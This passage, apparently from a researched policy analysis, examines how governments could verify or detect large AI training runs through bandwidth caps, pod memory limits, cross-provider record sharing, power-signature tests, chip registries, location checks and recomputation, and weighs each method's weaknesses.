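Lucid Computing's cap, 1 Gbit/s per pod averaged over a minute, is the loosest of the four. It is at least twice the bandwidth that Lucid expects the heaviest permitted inference to need, so customers should hardly notice it. In the 100-billion-parameter example, it would not slow DiLoCo at all. Lucid therefore also restricts how much memory a pod has and which pod receives a given request.

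The memory restriction works because serving a model at 8 bits takes only one byte per parameter, plus some space for the requests in progress, while training it takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter on Lucid's assumptions. A pod just large enough to serve a model is therefore far too small to train it.

Lucid's example pod is a rack of 72 chips with 13.5 TB of fast chip memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. Lucid estimates that current frontier models are about this size. Training a model ten times as large would take 480 to 960 TB, so a single replica would have to span 36 to 71 pods. Most of the traffic within the replica would then have to cross the capped links at every step, and DiLoCo does not reduce that traffic.

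The third restriction replaces the usual system for distributing requests with a router that sends each one to a random pod. This makes little difference to a customer, because every pod holds the same model. But a training run split over many pods has to deliver each intermediate result to the pod that holds the next part of the model, and random routing would send most results to the wrong pod.

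Lucid combines these effects in a formula for the minimum slowdown:

slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

τ is the number of tokens per second that one pod could process without restrictions, S the number of pods that share one replica, and b the number of bytes sent per token between neighbouring parts of the model. f is the share of pods that hold the right part, and β is the cap. In the case most favourable to a violator, the replica also uses the slower memory attached to the servers' ordinary processors, which reduces S to 16 and makes f 1/16. Lucid sets τ at 12,000 and b at 8 KB, which assumes that activations can be compressed fourfold.

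Each token crosses 15 boundaries between pods, once forward and once back, so it needs 30 × 8 KB = 240 KB of traffic. At 125 MB per second, a pod could handle about 520 tokens per second instead of 12,000, which is 23 times slower. Random routing multiplies this slowdown by 16, to about 370 times. Lucid rounds the result down and claims a slowdown of at least 350 times, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times.

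Almost no one could then carry out a large run. Lucid considers a run of 10²⁷ operations, which about 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months. At a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 pods with a total of 720,000 chips would need four years.

Lucid says it has not yet implemented the design or let anyone try to defeat it, though it plans to do both. The company would also benefit commercially if governments adopted such a system. An AI model generated the appendix that contains the calculation, and the appendix has mistakes. It gives about 10 billion parameters as the size of the largest public DiLoCo-style runs, although Covenant-72B had finished months earlier. It also treats the exchange between replicas, about 2 MB per token, as negligible next to the traffic inside a replica, which its own formula puts at about 1 MB before routing. This second mistake doesn't weaken the claimed minimum,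 since including the exchange would make training slower still. But someone should check the whole calculation independently before a government relies on it.

The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Raising the cap to 10 Gbit/s would divide the slowdown by ten. If two more unproven techniques both worked, the minimum slowdown would be about 140-fold, according to the appendix. The cap accounts for only a factor of 23 in the 370-fold slowdown, so the design depends heavily on the router working as intended and on auditors being able to confirm this.

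The design's most important limit, which Lucid acknowledges, is that it is meant to stop only the training of models larger than those the pods are allowed to serve. Based on Lucid's memory figures, one pod could hold everything needed to train a model with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters. The 100-billion-parameter example needs at most about 1.6 TB, an eighth of the pod's fast memory. The design also doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside a single pod.

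A verifier could make the pods smaller, but then they would serve large models less efficiently or not at all. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits already doesn't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a verifier could allow pods of only four chips where it also wants to rule out inference on large models. Memory limits therefore suit an agreement that freezes model size at the current frontier better than one that forbids training altogether. They also loosen over time if the permitted models grow, since larger models need larger pods.

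Lucid's restrictions would burden operators more than a plain cap. Pods could no longer search the web or run code, so a separate system outside the pod would have to do both and return the results as new requests. Each request may reach a different pod, so it would also have to include the whole conversation so far. Researchers who install software or debug models interactively could not work in such a pod. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with similar constraints, designed for security. It finds that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them less suitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

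### Seeing every link

All these calculations assume that there are no unmonitored links. A cap of 1 MB per second achieves nothing if another connection carries 1 GB per second, so the verifier has to establish that no such connection exists, mostly through guards, cameras and inspections.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out what this would require between rival governments. His paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The verifier would continuously monitor four things:

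- who enters and leaves the building, and which devices they touch
- whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals
- the cables of its own monitoring equipment
- the perimeter of the site

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of other equipment, including the sensors. Cankaya assumes that neither side will ever trust a chip the other has made, even after inspecting it. He therefore proposes that several parties separately build simple devices and compare their results.

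*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the verifier should monitor the supply of network equipment, in case someone has modified a slow component to run faster, and might enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. It describes these problems as likely to be solvable. Lucid, too, would have inspectors open the servers to look for undeclared network parts, but leaves a full analysis of physical security to later work. None of the proposals has shown in practice that a verifier can account for every link in a large data center, so this premise has the least evidence. A complete inspection would still cover only declared sites.

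Perfect security may not be necessary, however. Cankaya argues that a government that wants to cheat in secret behaves differently from an ordinary attacker, who can fail many times and try again. A single detected attempt exposes the whole violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the loss from being caught would be ten times the possible gain from a secret training run, a detection probability of just over 10 percent is enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks can together reach that probability, provided that no single failure disables them all.

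Cankaya doubts that coarse measurements, such as the share of computation spent on training, can enforce a detailed agreement. Byte counts have a similar weakness, because a verifier can't tell from them which model a pod is running or for what purpose. He would instead have network taps record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters and leaves the servers, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier would later choose random samples, and a sealed computer would rerun them to check that the declared model produced those outputs. This could identify individual computations, but both sides would have to trust the sealed computer with confidential data, and the check would have to allow for chips that give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. A cap avoids both problems, which is why Lucid presents its design as a first stage that governments could deploy sooner.

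*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also considers bandwidth limiters feasible within about a year, but argues that limits on communication might not slow training much by themselves, especially reinforcement learning. It recommends combining them with reruns of sampled outputs, regular erasure of the chips' memory, or proof that the declared work accounts for nearly all of a server's computation or memory.

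False alarms are the other practical difficulty. A burst of image requests, a reloaded model or a faulty counter could set off an alert like the prototype's. If the verifier treated every alert as a violation, the agreement would soon break down, but if it accepted every explanation, a cheater could always blame a malfunction. Cankaya recommends measuring typical errors before deployment and agreeing in advance on how an investigation would escalate. A hard cap should lead to fewer disputes than an alert, because it slows unusual traffic without anyone having to determine the cause.

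## Detecting a run spread over several sites

A verifier at a declared data center can put a meter on every link it finds. But when a training run is spread over several sites, each observer usually sees only part of it, and someone has to combine their records to recognise the run. How hard this is depends on who owns the sites and who carries the data between them.

| | One operator's declared sites | Parts of a run at several cloud providers | Small undeclared sites |
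|---|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | Private fibre | Internet or leased lines | Public internet |
| Who can measure the traffic | The operator and a verifier with access | Each provider, for its own part | Each internet provider, for its own customers |
| Whether anyone can join the records | Yes, with the operator's cooperation | Only if the providers share them | Only with help from many internet providers, often in several countries |
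| Ordinary traffic that looks similar | Backups, copying of stored data between data centers | Backups, database replication, transfers of datasets and models | Backups, video calls, uploads of video and other large files |

### One operator's declared sites

A large operator's ordinary training traffic is hard to mistake for other traffic. NVIDIA's two-site run would have needed more than 500 Gbit/s if the sites exchanged gradients every ten seconds. Companies also copy stored data between their data centers, but backups mostly flow one way, and copies of customer data tend to rise and fall with customers' daily activity.

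Low-communication methods make training traffic harder to tell apart from storage traffic. In the 100-billion-parameter example, a replica using 4-bit DiLoCo sends 4.3 TB a day, which a large storage system could easily match. The company that owns the fibre may not be able to help, because if it leases out unlit fibre, the operator attaches its own equipment and the owner does not measure the traffic.

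At declared sites, though, the verifier can ask the operator to explain a traffic flow and then check the explanation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device for such checks, placed where a data center connects to the outside world. Like the network taps in Cankaya's proposal, it would record fingerprints of all passing traffic. If the verifier later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to show that its declared work produced traffic with the same fingerprints.

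With a device at every site, the verifier could also compare the records from both ends of a link. Regular traffic that left one declared site but never reached another declared site would point to an undeclared participant. But the device is only a schematic design so far, and it would miss any link the verifier had not found.

### A run split among cloud providers

Several laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act does so above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ until January 2025, when the new administration revoked it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them.

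Developers could evade such thresholds through compute structuring, which means splitting a training run into parts that each fall below the threshold. The term comes from banking, where money launderers break up a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes it much more feasible to run the parts in parallel at different cloud providers, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They suggest that a provider might detect such a run from the volume of data a customer's chips exchange and the addresses they contact. But each provider would see only its own part, so detection will be difficult unless providers share information. They think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is advancing too slowly.

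*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is more optimistic about prevention. It estimates that a developer might need more than ten providers to stay under a threshold, and describes finding that many with enough capacity as "a formidable challenge". But it agrees that combining records from different companies would be hard.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for putting the parts back together. They make five assumptions:

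1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the operations, duration, internal bandwidth and outside traffic of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body, perhaps under customer codes instead of names.
5. The developer wants the finished model within about 18 months.

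Providers already collect most of the data that the method needs, but they share little of it. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. Under their fifth assumption, detection succeeds if it forces a developer to spread the work over three years or more, because frontier AI will have advanced by then.

The method has two stages. In the first, each provider compares a workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. The provider classes the workload as training if it exceeds all three, as potential training if it exceeds one or two, and as something else if it exceeds none. The provider doesn't need to test work that the customer declares as training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations where the law sets 10²⁶, so that the parts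 of a larger run still exceed the threshold.

In the second stage, the providers or the central body take all of one customer's possible training workloads and add up the operations of

- workloads that ran one after another
- workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, D
- combinations of both.

An inspector then investigates if any total exceeds the legal threshold or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

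Suppose a customer rents one cluster from each of three providers, and each cluster performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations. No provider sees a run above 10²⁶. But all three workloads are above 10²⁴, and if they exchange more data than D, the method counts them as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and flags the customer.

### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist argue that the method is effective but do not test it on providers' records. Their main argument is that disguising a workload can only add activity, so the computation that training needs will still count toward a threshold on operations. Splitting a run into consecutive parts doesn't change the total number of operations. Parallel parts have to exchange data, and even a thousandth of the usual amount would be large for a frontier model and would recur at regular intervals. They admit one failure case, in which developers learn to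 train the parts with almost no exchange and the method cannot connect them. One possibility is a mixture-of-experts model whose sub-networks are trained separately and combined only at the end, though nobody has shown that this works at the frontier.

The method's success therefore depends on the threshold D. Seferis and Fist would set it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. In the 100-billion-parameter example, sending 200 GB every ten seconds for 100 days comes to about 173 petabytes, and dividing by 1,000 gives a D of 173 TB. Over the same 100 days, a DiLoCo replica with 4-bit values would exceed D by sending about 430 TB, while the strongest published compression would reduce the total to about 23 TB. A D of 17 TB would catch both, but that is only 170 GB a day, and many companies move more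 than that between their rented servers. The method ignores most of this ordinary traffic because it counts only exchanges between possible training workloads, though Seferis and Fist did not measure how many innocent customers it would flag.

The speed threshold raises the same problem. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the theoretical speed of roughly 1,000 H100 chips. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford frontier training. But the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s by Epoch AI's count, would be enough for more than 15,000 groups of that size. Large companies own many of these chips, so the number of customers to inspect would be much smaller, though probably still more than a handful.

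Some of their reasons for reassurance are also out of date. They wrote that low-communication training had worked only for models of up to a billion parameters, with four servers. Covenant-72B has since trained a model 72 times that size, with up to 20 participants at a time. Their argument that such runs are about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs still holds when size is measured in computation.

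Adding up a run across providers also depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Ansari cites a similar result of 95 percent from a university cluster, but warns that accuracy falls when customers distribute training across providers.

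The method also covers only rented chips, because a company that trains on its own hardware has no provider to report it. Even with rented chips, providers can't combine one customer's accounts if they believe the accounts belong to different companies.

### How many organizations own enough chips

If few organizations have enough chips to train a dangerous model, governments could monitor those organizations and rely less on monitoring network traffic. In March 2025, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies owned data centers with enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing power. Heim and Pilz thought secret construction was unlikely, because each data center would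 still be conspicuous, as would laying fibre between the sites.

Whether this still holds depends on which models a government wants to control. The next table shows how many H100 chips could perform each amount of computation in 100 days, assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and that splitting the run does not reduce its efficiency. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the thresholds.

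| Threshold or model | Operations | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 |

Later evidence supports Heim and Pilz's argument for frontier runs, since a run like Grok 4 would need far more chips than any internet run has gathered. But the argument fails at the lower thresholds. The proposed treaty would allow but monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B all fall within that range, and their organizers recruited contributors over the internet. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the treaty's limit, and each participant needed only one server.

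Smuggling is another reason a short list of known owners might be incomplete. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. Rahman's price assumptions imply about $41,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, so $100 million would buy roughly 2,400 chips. In 100 days, these chips could perform a little over 8 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU threshold. Rounds is promoting a bill against smuggling, so his office has a reason to stress the problem, but even one deal of this size would matter under a strict treaty.

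### Small sites on the public internet

Rahman simulated training spread over undeclared sites and concluded that, even at internet speeds, it could exceed every proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than ordinary training. He also concluded that monitoring internet traffic would be a very weak defence. His simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Results from Covenant-72B matched the simulator's predictions, but nobody has tested them at larger scales. A run that exceeds a threshold may also produce a weaker model than its compute suggests. Rahman estimates that the largest simulated run would use 10²⁶ operations to produce a model no better than an efficient run at one site could produce with about a fifth as many.

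An internet provider usually serves only a few of a run's sites. To see the whole run, an authority would have to collect connection records from many companies, and most of those records would be about people with no involvement in AI. It would then have to distinguish training traffic from backups, video calls and large uploads. In the 100-billion-parameter example, the strongest compression reduces the average upload rate to 22 Mbit/s, which an ordinary fast connection can carry. Rahman does not measure how often innocent customers produce similar traffic.

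Training sites are also rare among internet connections, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10 million connections are training sites, and a detector flags 90 percent of the training sites and 0.1 percent of the other connections. It would flag 900 training sites and about 10,000 other connections.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
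| Training sites | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other connections | about 10,000 | about 9,989,000 | 9,999,000 |

About one alert in 12 would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01 percent for half of the alerts to be real. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, even though it used readings from the chips themselves, which reveal more than encrypted traffic does. At that rate, the detector would produce about 306,000 false alerts.

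A second, independent test would help a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe a test that detects the rhythm of training steps in a site's electricity use. On simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent when the operator did not try to hide. If it worked equally well on the 10,900 flagged connections in the invented example, it would flag about 860 of the training sites and only 100 of the others.

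Power readings could partly replace the regular pattern that low-communication training removes from network traffic. The chips in a DiLoCo replica still take their inner steps together, so their power use should still have a regular rhythm. Over a full day, the test based on power readings still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective method of hiding this rhythm. In small-scale training, that method required 93 to 267 percent more computation.

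However, the test needs at least two readings per second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter provides. Kimpson and colleagues designed it for a monitored computing cluster, and it might do worse at a small site that shares a building with other equipment. The two tests might also make the same mistakes. For instance, scientific simulations can produce regular patterns in both traffic and power use.

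### Evidence other than traffic

When investigators can no longer infer a run's size, location or purpose from its traffic, they need other evidence. The table lists what missing information each kind of evidence can supply, and Rahman's ratings of how well it would work against private groups and against states.

| Evidence | Lost signal it replaces | Against private groups | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
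| Chip registry | Total traffic, as a measure of a run's size | High, with location checks | Medium, with location checks |
| Location checks | Endpoints | Rated with the registry | Rated with the registry |
| Memory threshold | High peak rates, as a sign of a large cluster | Medium | Medium |
| Purchase records | Total traffic, before training begins | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose of the traffic | High | Low |
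| Inspections | What the endpoints contain | Medium | Medium |
| Recomputation of logged work | The contents of the traffic | – | – |

A chip registry works however a developer divides a run, because splitting a run reduces its network traffic but usually increases the number of chips it needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests testing a registry by asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved the chips to a forbidden country would struggle to return them in time. But many chips already in use are unregistered, and tracking resales abroad requires foreign governments to cooperate. A state that makes its own chips could also leave them out of the registry.

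Location checks show where a registered chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic key that identifies it. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after four milliseconds, the signal covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A late answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because its connection may be slow. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check doesn't work while a chip is in transit or offline, and they warn that someone who controls the network or the servers could falsify the result, which is easier for a state than for a company.

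The Chip Security Act, which may soon become US law, would require exporters to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA staff had privately told him the company could verify chip locations. NVIDIA did not confirm this. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders later agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

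Registration rules for clusters don't depend on observing traffic, but their thresholds vary widely. The revoked US order covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, and only if fast links connected the chips. Ansari gives the minimum link speed as 100 Gbit/s and Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s, perhaps because Rahman includes the later draft rule that would have implemented the order. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a threshold about 6,300 times lower than the US order's.

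Rahman recommends adding a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the capacity of 16 H100 chips. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory a replica needs. A replica in the 100-billion-parameter example needs at least 1.2 TB, so the threshold would cover replicas of roughly that size and above. In Rahman's simulations, the threshold raised the cost of an illicit 10²⁵-operation run by about half and required around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more equipment, more staff and more chances of discovery. But a registration rule only creates a duty to report, and a state that breaks an agreement will not report its own sites.

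Purchase records can reveal a large stock of chips before anyone starts training. An auditor can follow a sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, and compare the amounts at each stage. But the trail often ends at a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald note that documents can be forged, that buyers can conceal who owns them, and that US sellers are generally not liable for what a later owner does without their knowledge. They expect the method to work only against buyers of low to moderate sophistication.

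Investigations can also take years. US authorities have been examining since 2024 whether the Singapore company Megaspeed diverted NVIDIA chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it follows the law. A state could avoid leaving any purchase records abroad by buying from its own manufacturers.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the chips are doing even when the network traffic is encrypted. Spreading a run over more sites makes a whistleblower more likely, because each site needs people to install and maintain the equipment. If each worker had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the run (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent with a staff of 20 and 87 percent with a staff of 200. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would pay people who report chip smuggling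 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, but the House had not yet approved it. Rahman suggests extending such rewards to unauthorized training. Rewards would be much less effective against a state, which can restrict what each worker knows, punish leaks and keep its staff out of reach of foreign protection.

An inspector can confirm what is at a suspected site, and the equipment there may lead to other sites. But inspections are slow. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year under their nuclear arms treaty. At that rate, checking all 10,900 alerts in the invented example would take about 600 years. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a case in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server company Super Micro of filling racks with non-working copies of servers they had already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during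 the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to verify everyone's identity and check that the machines run.

When a state is behind the training run, the harder problem is knowing where to look. International inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s partly because they concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared. Finding one training site might not stop the run. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized run would have no central point where a government could shut it down. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together instead of one by one.

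Recomputation can show whether an operator described its training work accurately. Ansari describes a scheme in which the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and a record of the training data. The verifier chooses two consecutive copies of the parameters, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the later copy. DiLoCo suits this scheme because each site trains independently between synchronizations. A verifier with the starting parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the data could repeat one site's training between two synchronizations without involving the other sites.

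In the 100-billion-parameter example, a 100-day run has 8,640 intervals per replica. If the operator had falsified 5 percent of them, a random sample of 45 would include at least one false interval with a probability of 90 percent:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

Repeating 45 intervals would take 12.5 hours on a cluster as fast as the replica. Ansari considers such schemes plausible but in need of more research. The method also needs a log to check, which a state training at a secret site won't provide. The verifier would first need evidence of chips or electricity use that the declared work can't account for.
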